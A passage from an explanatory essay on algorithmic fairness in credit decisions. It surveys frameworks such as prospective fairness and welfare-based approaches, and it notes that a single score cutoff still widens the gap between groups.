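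Several frameworks propose checking both the decision and the result. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024), which is about long-term unemployment, argues for "prospective fairness", which compares the world before an algorithm is used with the world it is likely to produce. Before switching rules, a lender could forecast each group's scores or debts under the old rule and the new one. Schwöbel and Remmers want decision-makers to state their ethical goal, how they measure it and the later effects they expect, so that other people can challenge each part. *Fairness vs Performance* proposes judging the whole decision rule, including whether approval helps or harms people, alongside the decision-maker's own goals.

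None of these removes the need to choose when the goals conflict. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, compare the usual group rules with the choices people would make if they didn't know who they would be in society, and conclude that the two approaches are fundamentally different. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical. He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection to what happens to people, and that judging its harms requires looking at the organisation and politics around it.

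Such a choice remains with the single cutoff. It treats equal scores equally and does the most for each group's average, but the gap between the groups still widens by 28.5 points, exactly as it would under the profit-maximising rule. Someone who thinks the gap itself is unjust would want more. Cheaper credit or help with missed bills might narrow the gap, but neither is a decision about whom to approve.
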